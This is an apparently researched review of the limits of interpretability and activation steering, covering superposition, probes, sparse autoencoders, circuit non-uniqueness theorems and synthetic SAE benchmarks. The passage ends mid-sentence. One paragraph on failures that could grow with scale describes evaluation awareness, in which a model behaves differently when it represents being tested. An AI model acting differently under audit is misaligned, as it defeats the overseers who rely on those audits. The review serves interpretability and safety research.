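# The limits of interpretability and activation steering, and which of them persist in more capable AI models

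## What the methods do and what counts as a failure

Interpretability is the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Mechanistic interpretability, one branch of the field, examines the numbers that pass between a network's parts and tries to describe the computation in terms a person can follow. In activation steering, an engineer changes some of these numbers while the network runs to change its behaviour. Both matter for AI safety because developers design a language model's training procedure but not the mechanisms that training produces. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it, and warns that this gap may widen as models grow.

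### Activations and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Most current models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and pass it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately with thousands of simple units called neurons. An activation is the vector that the network produces at one layer for one token. After the last layer, a matrix converts the activation into a score for each token in the vocabulary.

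Each part of a layer takes a linear projection of the vector as input and adds its output back to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats this running vector, called the residual stream, as a channel through which the layers communicate. At any depth, it equals the original token vector plus everything that earlier layers have added, and what one layer writes stays there until another removes it. Rotating the stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, leaves the model's behavior unchanged, so there is no reason to expect an individual coordinate, such as the 500th, to represent anything.

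Space in the residual stream is also scarce. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, but a single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. At that ratio, the first 25 layers of a 50-layer model have 100 neurons for every dimension of the stream.

### Features, directions and superposition

If single coordinates carry no meaning, directions might. A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's plans, that the network is thought to represent: that the text is in French, say, or that the next line should end in "rabbit". The linear representation hypothesis holds that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, that its intensity corresponds to the distance along that direction, and that several features at once simply add up:

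h = x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + x₃d₃ + …

Here h is the activation, each d is a vector of length 1, and each x is the strength of one feature. The best-known illustration comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis, that some concepts have directions, from a strong version, that all do. The successes of several methods below support the weak version, but counterexamples have refuted the strong version for some models. The field spends much of its effort looking for features, but nobody has a satisfactory formal definition of the term.

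Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so that their directions overlap. Overlap causes interference: when one feature is active, others look slightly active too. The price is low if features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active, because then two overlapping features seldom collide. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed this happening in very small networks. They trained a network to squeeze a list of features x into fewer dimensions with a matrix W and then recover it:

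x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a learned offset. When features were often active together, the network kept only as many as it had dimensions and dropped the rest. When features were rarely active, it stored extra ones in overlapping directions. This shows that superposition occurs in these toy networks, but it remains a disputed hypothesis for large language models.

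An example with three directions is small enough to work by hand and shows most of the problems. The three unit vectors lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. This is the best arrangement for a toy network that must fit three equally important and equally rare features into two dimensions. The dot product of any two vectors is cos 120° = −0.5. Reading a feature means taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction, then clipping negative results to zero.

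| State of the network | Three readings | After clipping |
|---|---|---|
| First feature active at strength 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second active at strength 1 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three active at strength 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Second active at strength 1, first direction added by steering | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

When one feature is active, clipping gives the correct reading for all three. When two are active, each lowers the other's reading by 0.5, so both read at half strength. Doubling every reading would correct the two-feature row but make the one-feature row wrong. When all three are active, their vectors cancel, and the activation is the same as when none are active.

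The last row is about control. Adding the first direction raises the first reading by 1 and lowers each of the other two by 0.5, so the second reading drops from 1 to 0.5 even though the second feature wasn't the target. Doubling the strength lowers the second reading to zero.

### The methods

A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from activations. In its usual form it computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

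where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and p is the estimated probability that the property is present. A researcher collects activations from examples with known labels, fits the weights w and the offset b, and then checks the probe on examples it has not seen. The researcher has to choose the property in advance. A high score establishes that the information is there and that a linear formula can get it out. Whether the model itself makes any use of it is a separate matter.

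A sparse autoencoder (SAE) requires no such choice. It is a second network that rebuilds activations from a few active entries in a large learned dictionary of directions. An encoder matrix E computes how active each entry is, and a decoder matrix D, whose columns are the dictionary, adds the active directions together:

a = ReLU(Eh + b)
ĥ = Da + c
loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + …)

The first term of the loss penalises bad reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases with every unit of activity in a. Raising λ gives fewer active entries and a less accurate reconstruction. A person or another language model labels each entry only after training, by looking at the texts on which it is active. Sharkey and colleagues call the entries "latents" to distinguish them from the features they are supposed to match. The distinction matters because the loss depends only on reconstruction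 accuracy and sparsity, not on whether the latents match real features. The hope is that real features are the best way to achieve both.

Probes and SAEs describe what is present at one point in the network. To explain how the network produces a behaviour, such as copying a name from earlier in the sentence, researchers propose a circuit, which is a subset of the network's components and connections that carries out that behaviour. The usual check, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines as a completeness test, keeps the circuit intact, replaces the internal values outside it with values from a baseline, and measures whether the behaviour survives. If it does, the circuit carries enough information to produce the behaviour, though other circuits might also pass the test.

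Attribution graphs extend the idea to features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025) first build an approximate copy of the model, replacing its MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. This is a relative of the SAE that learns to reproduce the MLPs' outputs from sparsely active features. For a given prompt, they then draw a graph whose nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the candidate outputs, and "error nodes" that hold whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. The weight of an edge is the activity of the source feature multiplied by the strength of its connection to the target. With the error nodes included, the copy gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, though it may compute that output differently.

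Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. Given an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model outputs "Austin". The graph shows features for Dallas feeding features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce the answer. It also shows a more direct path to the answer. To test this, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and switched on California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then output "Sacramento". This result is much better evidence than the graph alone, which Lindsey and colleagues treat only as a source of hypotheses.

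Steering drops the aim of explanation. A steering vector v is a direction that an engineer adds to the activations at a chosen layer:

v = (mean of h over prompts that show the behaviour) − (mean of h over prompts that do not)
h ← h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes away from the behaviour. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) and much of the literature use this recipe. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) builds the two sets from multiple-choice questions. Each question appears in both sets, followed in one by the answer that fits the behaviour and in the other by the answer that does not. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) lists the main variants. The earliest uses a single pair of prompts. Another shifts only the attention heads whose activations best separate true statements from false ones.

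All of these depend on the two sets of prompts differing only in the intended concept. If they also differ in length, syntax or answer format, the vector may encode those differences instead, as *AutoLexSteer* (2026) points out. In the three-direction example, suppose the prompts that show the behaviour activate the first feature and, by accident, the second, while the other prompts activate neither. The difference of means is then d₁ + d₂, which equals −d₃. An engineer who adds this vector to turn up the first feature also turns up the second and pushes strongly against the third.

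The newest family translates activations into text. A natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced at Anthropic, is a pair of language models that train together. One, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a short description of it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) puts the contrast with SAEs, ordinary English takes the place of the learned dictionary. The score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

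FVE = 1 − (mean of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (mean of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here ĥ is the rebuilt activation and h̄ is the average activation. A perfect copy scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The score measures how well the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from the text, so a sentence can raise it without being true. A related tool, the activation oracle, is a single model that answers a question about an activation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes it as a lightly retrained version of the model under study.

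### Four kinds of failure

An explanation of a model can leave out some of its computation. Attribution graphs do this by design, because they copy the model's attention patterns for each prompt without explaining them. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model completes the invented name "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", but the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. They suspect that the word matters mainly by affecting where the model directs its attention, which the graph does not cover. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even there it captured only a small part of the mechanism. The main safety concern is that a circuit can account for average behaviour but miss a pathway that ordinary prompts never activate.

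An explanation can also be plausible but entirely false. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes what the model actually computes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which standard brain-scan statistics showed signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. The paper collects cases in which saliency maps, probes, SAEs and circuit searches returned plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. In the paper's own demonstration, a probe on a randomised language model classified the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences at better than chance. This was possible because random weights still turn different words into different vectors, so some information about sentiment survives. It would be a mistake to conclude from the probe's accuracy that the network had learned to compute sentiment.

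In text translation, falsehood takes the form of confabulation, which is a false claim in a machine-written explanation, stated as if it had come from the activation. For example, an NLA given a passage about a historical dynasty might name a king whom the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that such claims usually get the theme right and the details wrong, which makes them easy to believe.

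An explanation can also be true but of little use for changing behaviour. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 400 medical messages to Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Physicians had judged that 144 of the messages described a hazard, and the model caught 65 of those in its replies. A probe on the model's activations did far better, with an AUROC (the chance that a random hazardous message scores above a random harmless one) of 0.982. But intervening on the activations helped little. A steering vector at the highest strength tested rescued 19 of the 79 missed hazards and lost 4 that the model had caught. Forcing up the 20 SAE entries most associated with hazards changed no verdicts.

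Parts of this result are weaker than they look. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous messages for the study, whereas 188 of the 256 harmless ones came from real patients, so a probe that only told invented messages from real ones would score about 0.83. The SAE was barely sparse, with about 1,455 of its 16,384 entries active on a typical token. Increasing random entries had no effect either, which suggests that the intervention itself wasn't working. The steering result does not depend on the SAE, though, and steering left three quarters of the errors uncorrected. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) proposes making this kind of usefulness a criterion for the whole field, so that a finding should guide some decision outside interpretability. That seems right for safety work, but an explanation can be correct and worth having before anyone can act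 on it.

Finally, an explanation may hold only on the data it was fitted to. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model and a set of examples in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that is active on exactly these people could represent "doctor" or "male", and tests within the set can't show which. One reading implies that the model is biased and the other does not. They also cite a real SAE feature for refusing harmful requests, which was identified on chat conversations and failed to generalise to ordinary web text. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) observes that most of the field's successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, so this failure may be more common than published results suggest.

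One method can fail in several of these ways at once. In the three-direction example, clipped readings pass every test that presents one feature at a time. When two features appear together, the strengths are wrong, and when all three appear, the readings miss all of them.

### What should happen as models grow

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* instead groups failures by statistical cause. A result may change with the random seed or the sample. There may be no explanation of the permitted form that fits, or several incompatible ones may fit equally well. The quantity measured may not be the one the claim is about. This grouping is more useful for questions about scale, because the cause of a failure determines how a larger model or a larger budget will affect it.

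Some failures come from the tool, such as a dictionary that is too small, too little training data or poor optimisation. These should shrink when researchers put more resources into the tool without changing the model. Whether they shrink in practice as models grow depends on how many resources the tool then needs. Sharkey and colleagues note that an SAE typically has more parameters than the layer it describes, and that nobody knows whether the resources it needs, relative to the model's, rise or fall with model size.

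Other limits come from an assumption behind the tool, for instance that features are single directions or that they are sparse. A bigger dictionary does little to fix these, and whether they ease with scale depends on whether larger models satisfy the assumption better or worse. That is hard to predict, as interference shows. If the three-direction example had a third dimension, the directions could be at right angles and would not interfere. But a larger network may use the extra room to store extra features. In the toy networks of *Toy Models of Superposition*, whenever there were many more features than dimensions, doubling the dimensions doubled the number of features stored, so they were just as crowded as before. If larger models follow that pattern, size alone will not reduce interference.

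Failures can also originate in the model itself. Large networks often have several routes to the same output, each sufficient on its own, so when a researcher disables one, another compensates. An accurate description of any one route is then incomplete, however good the tool. Evaluation awareness can also cause failures. This is a model's internal representation that it is being tested, whether or not its output mentions this. If the model behaves differently when that representation is present, an audit may correctly describe its behaviour during tests but mislead about its behaviour outside them. Such failures could well grow as models become more capable.

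A failure carries over if it appears at a similar or higher rate in a larger or more capable model under a comparable test. Comparable tests are hard to design because results depend on the size of the tool as well as the model. An SAE of fixed size will usually capture less of a bigger model, even if the bigger model is no harder to explain in principle. Separating the two causes takes at least two comparisons, one that enlarges the tool while the model stays fixed and one that enlarges both together. The failures must also be failures of the interpretability or steering method. Orgad and colleagues argue that hallucination, bias and adversarial brittleness persist or worsen with scale, but those are faults in model behavior. They are a reason to want interpretability, but they don't show whether its own failures will persist.

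## Mathematical results on what can be recovered

Some limits on interpretability follow from proofs that hold for networks of any size. They concern which algorithm a network runs and which of its parts run it, both of which any explanation of a behaviour has to identify. Some researchers find a circuit first and then interpret it, while others start with a candidate algorithm and search the network for it. With either approach, many different explanations can pass the same tests.

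### Many circuits for one behaviour

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Their network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which is 0 or 1, and six nodes:

v₁ = x₂
v₂ = v₃ = x₁
v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂
v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0

Exclusive or (⊕) gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, so any value combined with itself gives 0. The network's output is the exclusive or of all six nodes. The duplicates cancel, which leaves x₂.

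A circuit here is a subset of the nodes, and it is faithful if combining only those nodes also gives x₂ for all four possible inputs. Of the 64 subsets, 16 do. The node v₁ is enough alone, and so is the pair v₂ and v₄, which has no node in common with it. Researchers usually prefer small circuits, but "small" can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues define four grades of minimality, and enumerating the subsets of their example shows how far each one narrows the field:

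| Grade | Requirement beyond faithfulness | Circuits that qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is some node whose removal breaks the circuit | 16 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single node breaks it | 8 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of nodes breaks it | 5 |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer nodes | 1 |

Only the strictest grade identifies a single circuit, and it does so partly by luck. If the network had two more nodes that carry x₂, it would still output x₂, but three circuits would tie for smallest, and the number of faithful circuits would rise from 16 to 64.

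The ambiguity extends to algorithms. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that several algorithms can fit the same network and that one algorithm can fit different parts of it, and it proves a much stronger theorem.

### Almost any algorithm fits, given a flexible enough map

The theorem is about causal abstraction, a framework for testing whether a network implements a given algorithm. The researcher writes down the algorithm with its intermediate variables and picks a place in the network that might hold each one. The researcher then runs the network on one input, takes the value at the chosen place, inserts it into a run on another input, and makes the same swap in the algorithm. If the algorithm is a good description of the network, the outputs of the network and the algorithm should match. Interchange intervention accuracy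 is the share of swaps for which they match.

A variable may be spread over many neurons, so the researcher first passes the activation h through an invertible function φ, called an alignment map. The swap replaces some coordinates of φ(h), and φ⁻¹ turns the result back into an activation. Most studies allow only linear maps. The definition of causal abstraction has no such restriction, and Sutter and colleagues proved what follows without it. Their theorem has five assumptions:

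- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer, so no information is lost.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The algorithm's variables fit into the network's layers in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network already solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm that solves the task passes every swap test on the network, as long as the swapped values come from real inputs.

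The proof constructs φ one layer at a time. Each activation uniquely identifies its input, so a complex enough function of the activation can compute the value the algorithm's variable would have on that input. The map puts this value in one coordinate and keeps the remaining information in the spare ones. After a swap, φ⁻¹ has to return an activation that leads to the algorithm's answer, and the third assumption guarantees that one exists. The map can therefore perform the algorithm's entire computation, even if the network contains nothing that resembles the algorithm.

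Sutter and colleagues found in experiments that a flexible enough map can fit an algorithm almost perfectly to a language model that hasn't learned the task. They tested Pythia, a family of open language models, on sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The candidate algorithm has a single intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. With an eight-layer neural network mapping the model's activations to this variable, accuracy was near-perfect for the 410-million-parameter model at every stage of training, even when its weights were still random. The model only started to learn the task at around step 3,000. Linear maps came close to a perfect fit only on the fully trained model.

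These results are less damaging than they sound, because the theorem shows that a map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data. Sutter and colleagues describe such a map as "extreme overfitting". When they tested a learned map on names missing from its training data, accuracy was low. So testing maps on new names can rule out at least some false fits.

The theorem also no longer applies if φ is restricted to linear maps, but this restriction assumes that the network stores its variables linearly, which is part of what the researcher wanted to find out. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that the maps were computing part of the answer. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how flexible φ should be.

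### The cost of finding a circuit

Even when a researcher has a strict criterion, such as the smallest faithful circuit, finding the circuit that meets it may take too long. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) analysed this problem for multilayer perceptrons in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. They distinguish local circuits, which reproduce the network's output on one given input, from global circuits, which do so on every input.

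Deciding whether a local circuit of a given size exists is NP-complete. A candidate circuit is quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case, and none exists unless P = NP. The global version is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class most computer scientists believe is harder still, because even checking a candidate means ruling out failure on every possible input. Mathematicians prove such results by showing how to turn any instance of a problem already known to be hard into a network, so that a fast circuit finder would also solve that problem.

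The usual ways of simplifying a hard problem don't help much here. Even if the search is limited to small circuits, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 components out of 1,000, and Adolfi and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, no method avoids this kind of growth for several versions of the problem. Approximate answers are often just as hard to get. Counting the qualifying circuits is also hard, so in general nobody can measure how ambiguous a given explanation is.

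Circuits that meet weaker criteria can take much less computation to find. Adolfi and colleagues show that a binary search can find a quasi-minimal circuit. The researcher lists the components and removes them from the top. The circuit works with nothing removed and fails with everything removed, so at some point removing one more component breaks it. Halving the interval with each test finds such a component in about 20 tests for a million components. The greedy method that Hadad and colleagues use for locally minimal circuits may need a number of tests proportional to the square of the number of components, or around a trillion for the same million.

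The hardness results all concern the worst case. They prove that some networks are hard to explain, but trained networks may not be among them, which is the main reason not to read too much into the results. Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis but accept that training may produce structure that makes the search easier.

Hadad and colleagues offer some evidence that proving a circuit faithful can be manageable. They joined a network and its candidate circuit into one network with a shared input, then used verification software to bound the difference between the two outputs. The bound covers every point in a region around each test image, whereas ordinary methods check only a sample. On standard vision models, their method found circuits that were provably faithful over whole regions, while circuits found by sampling could stop matching the network after tiny changes to the input.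 These models were small, and the work doesn't show that verification would be practical for a large language model. It does show that guarantees are possible for some networks despite the worst-case theorem.

### When a sparse dictionary is unique

Many methods describe circuits and algorithms in terms of SAE latents, so it matters whether the data determine the dictionary. Suppose each activation is exactly h = Da, where D is a dictionary of directions and at most k entries of the code a are nonzero. *Position* (2025), which argues for measuring the consistency of SAE features, reduces the classical theory to two conditions. The codes must be diverse enough, and the dictionary must have a suitable structure. For example, it may satisfy the spark condition, which means that no two different codes with at most k nonzero entries give the same activation. When both conditions hold, the data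 determine D and a, apart from the order and scaling of the entries.

The three-direction example from the previous section meets the spark condition for k = 1 but not for k = 2. Turning on the first two features at strength 1 gives the same activation as turning on the third at strength −1. If strengths can't be negative, this particular ambiguity disappears.

*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) proves that a suitable set of samples is enough for uniqueness if it contains

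N = k × C(m, k)²

samples, where m is the number of directions and C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them. For a dictionary of 4,096 directions with 40 active at a time, a small one by current standards, N is more than 10¹⁹⁴. This number is sufficient rather than necessary, and fewer random samples typically do. But the gap between what the proof guarantees and what anyone could collect is enormous.

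*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves a uniqueness result for a more realistic case, in which the number of features is unknown and may exceed the number of dimensions. The proof still assumes a limit on the number of features in each data point, and at least as many data points as features.

These theorems are about whether the data contain the answer, but an SAE may miss it even when it is there. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies a simplified SAE with no offsets or sparsity penalty, whose decoder is the transpose of its encoder. If the true directions form opposite pairs or regular polygons, as in the toy networks, using them minimises the reconstruction loss, but the SAE's readings can still be wrong.

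In one example from Cui and colleagues, three features have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and the last two point in opposite directions. The SAE recovers strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the strongest feature gets a lower value than the weakest, even though the reconstruction is perfect. In another example, the three directions are 120 degrees apart and the strengths are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The SAE recovers 0.3, 0 and 0. Part of this loss is unavoidable, because strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 would give the same activation. Cui and colleagues prove that recovery becomes exact and unique only in the limit where features are so rare that two are almost never active at once.

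In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) require only that two SAE training runs on the same data agree, not that they find the true features. Even learning the same dictionary in both runs doesn't guarantee agreement. The paper proves that for some dictionaries, given any encoder, there is another that reconstructs equally well but activates different entries on some inputs.

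They also prove a positive result. Two runs nearly agree, up to the order and sign of the entries, if reconstruction error is low, entries appear in varied combinations and strengths, and the directions that appear in any two observed codes are close to perpendicular. The last condition matters most, and a short calculation for a fixed dictionary shows why. Near-perpendicular directions roughly preserve length, so

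‖D(a − a′)‖² ≥ (1 − δ)‖a − a′‖²

where δ measures the departure from perpendicular. If the codes a and a′ both rebuild the activation to within a distance e, the left side is at most (2e)², and the codes can differ by at most 2e/√(1 − δ). As the error goes to zero, so does the disagreement.

Results on real activations fall well short of this. Nelson and colleagues trained pairs of SAEs on Pythia-160M with 4,096 entries, 40 of them active at a time. After they matched the two dictionaries, paired directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, but the sets of active entries overlapped by only 0.40 (shared entries divided by all entries active in either), or about 23 shared entries out of 40. Allowing negative strengths raised the overlap to 0.63. Their most elaborate encoder reached 0.997 on synthetic data but only 0.375 on Pythia, even though it had the lowest reconstruction error there.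 They attribute this to the training process rather than the encoder's design.

No general theorem covers trained language models. The classical results assume that activations are exact sparse combinations of a fixed set of directions, which nobody has established for any large model. The condition that Nelson and colleagues propose is measurable on real data, but their theorem guarantees only agreement between runs, and two runs can agree on the wrong features.

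### Whether non-uniqueness matters, and whether size removes it

In the Boolean example, v₁ alone and the pair v₂ and v₄ both predict the output exactly for every input, so someone who only wants to predict outputs can use either. Nelson and colleagues claim that if two SAEs find different candidate mechanisms, they can't both be right, but this example suggests that their claim is too strong.

If an engineer edits the network by setting v₂ to 0, the output changes from x₂ to x₁ ⊕ x₂, though anyone who took v₁ to be the whole explanation would have expected no change. Setting v₁ to 0 instead makes the output always 0, which would surprise anyone who relied on v₂ and v₄. So explanations that agree on every input can still imply different effects for an intervention such as steering.

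Explanations can also match on every input tested but make different predictions on new ones, as with the neuron that could represent "doctor" or "male". Lee and colleagues therefore want interpretability claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. By that standard, several explanations are harmless as long as they make the same predictions for the new inputs and interventions that someone cares about.

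A larger network doesn't remove the ambiguity by itself. In the Boolean example, each extra pair of duplicate nodes quadruples the number of faithful circuits. The theorem of Sutter and colleagues requires a network with enough room for the algorithm's variables, a condition that larger networks meet more easily. Whether a dictionary is unique depends on how sparse the features are and how their directions are arranged, and the theorems don't cover how either changes as models grow.

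Stricter criteria reduce the number of acceptable explanations, but each has a limitation. They can require a linear map, success on unseen inputs, correct predictions about the effects of edits, or the smallest possible circuit. A linear map can't capture a variable that the network stores nonlinearly, tests on new inputs and edits cover only the cases that someone thought to try, and Adolfi and colleagues proved that the smallest circuit is hard to find.

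## Tests where the true features are known

Nobody has a complete list of the features inside a real language model, so researchers can't check an SAE's dictionary against one. To get a test with a known answer, they either generate artificial activations from directions they chose, and compare the dictionary with those directions, or apply the method to a network with random weights, where any learned concept it reports is a false positive. These tests help show whether ordinary SAE training finds the right dictionary when one exists, which the uniqueness theorems leave open.

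### Recovering planted features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time. Each sparse autoencoder (SAE) had a dictionary of exactly 3,200 entries and a target of 20 active entries, so a failure could not be due to the wrong dictionary size.

The four tested SAE designs limit activity in different ways. TopK keeps the 20 strongest entries for each activation, while BatchTopK keeps an average of 20 across a batch. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each entry. Matryoshka nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones and trains each to reconstruct the activation by itself.

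When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. With BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any entry. The researchers then made some features more common than others, as in real models, with frequencies from about 6% of samples to three in a million. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

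Explained variance is the same score as the FVE used for NLAs, and a small case shows how it can be high when recovery is low. A feature that is active with probability p at strength s contributes s²p(1 − p) to the variance. Suppose there are 100 independent features at right angles to each other, all with strength 1. Eight are active on 10% of samples and the other 92 on 0.3%:

common features: 8 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.72
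rare features: 92 × 0.003 × 0.997 ≈ 0.28

An SAE that reproduces the eight common features perfectly and ignores the rest recovers only 8% of the features but explains 72% of the variance. A feature's strength affects variance even more than how common it is, because strength is squared, so one feature at strength 5 contributes as much variance as 25 equally common features at strength 1.

This explanation is incomplete, because three of the designs also failed when every feature was equally common. Crowding probably accounts for the rest. For example, a dictionary could contain the opposites of the three directions 120 degrees apart, −d₁, −d₂ and −d₃. The three directions sum to zero, so d₁ = (−d₂) + (−d₃), and the dictionary can rebuild any activation exactly with at most two entries. It therefore explains all of the variance, even though every entry is at least 60 degrees away from every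 true direction. With 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, there are far more ways to substitute one combination for another. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK does better because its stricter limit allows fewer such substitutions.

The features in those tests are independent, whereas real concepts occur together and form hierarchies. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) added this structure to a larger benchmark with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Most of the features belong to trees, where, for example, a feature for golden retrievers can be active only when the feature for dogs is. The SAEs had 4,096 dictionary entries, fewer than the number of features, because this is probably also true of SAEs for real models.

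The best SAE design, Matryoshka, reached an F1 of about 0.88. This score combines how often the feature is present when an entry is active with how many of the feature's appearances the entry detects. Probes trained on the true labels reached 0.974 for the 4,096 most common features. SAEs are trained without those labels, but the probes' result shows that a linear formula could have read the features more accurately than the SAEs did.

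Another design, matching pursuit, picks entries one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before picking the next. It had the best reconstruction but recovered the true features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, its explained variance rose while it matched the true features less well. So its extra flexibility improved reconstruction by exploiting the overlap between directions.

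It isn't clear which design is best. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on this benchmark too, and Matryoshka came last while TopK again came first. The two teams used different sparsity settings and different measures of recovery.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat their benchmark as a minimum requirement, reasoning that an SAE that fails when every feature is a linear direction by construction has little hope on a real model. That is a reasonable presumption, but real activations may have structure that helps SAEs and that the synthetic data lacks. For example, toy networks learn feature directions that limit interference, whereas Korznikov and colleagues drew theirs at random. Nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they correlate, so researchers have to guess these values. Korznikov and colleagues expect SAEs to do worse on more realistic data. Stronger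 correlations slightly lowered F1 in the larger benchmark, which gives this some support.

### Dictionaries with random parts

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues replaced the missing answer key with a comparison. They trained SAEs with 73,728 entries on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, alongside three versions in which one part stays at or near its random starting values:

- In the frozen decoder, the dictionary consists of random directions that never change. Only the encoder learns, so training decides when to use each direction but not what the directions are.
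- In the frozen encoder, the encoder's directions are random and fixed, which largely determines the texts that activate each entry. Training adjusts the activation thresholds and the dictionary.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, the dictionary's directions start out random and can move a limited distance. After each training step, the program pulls back any direction whose cosine similarity with its starting point has dropped below 0.8.

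If the usual metrics measured whether an SAE has found the model's features, the fully trained version should score much higher on them. One of these metrics is automated interpretability, in which one language model labels an entry and another uses the label to predict which texts will activate that entry. Sparse probing picks the single entry that best separates two classes of text and measures how accurately it does so. Chance is 0.5 on both. Causal editing transfers some entries from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan while still giving its language as French.

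The best frozen version scored 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for the trained SAE, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. But different versions supplied these scores, as the results for BatchTopK show:

| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
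| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No frozen baseline matches the trained SAE on every metric. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. The paper's claim that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is therefore too strong. The small margins are still a problem for the metrics. On sparse probing, a dictionary of random directions gets most of the way from chance to the trained score. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of entries, some will correlate with almost any concept by luck.

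The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any entry starting within reach of a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵, and infer that the dictionary succeeds without finding features. This holds only if a match requires a cosine of 0.8. An entry can move to

v = 0.8r + 0.6u

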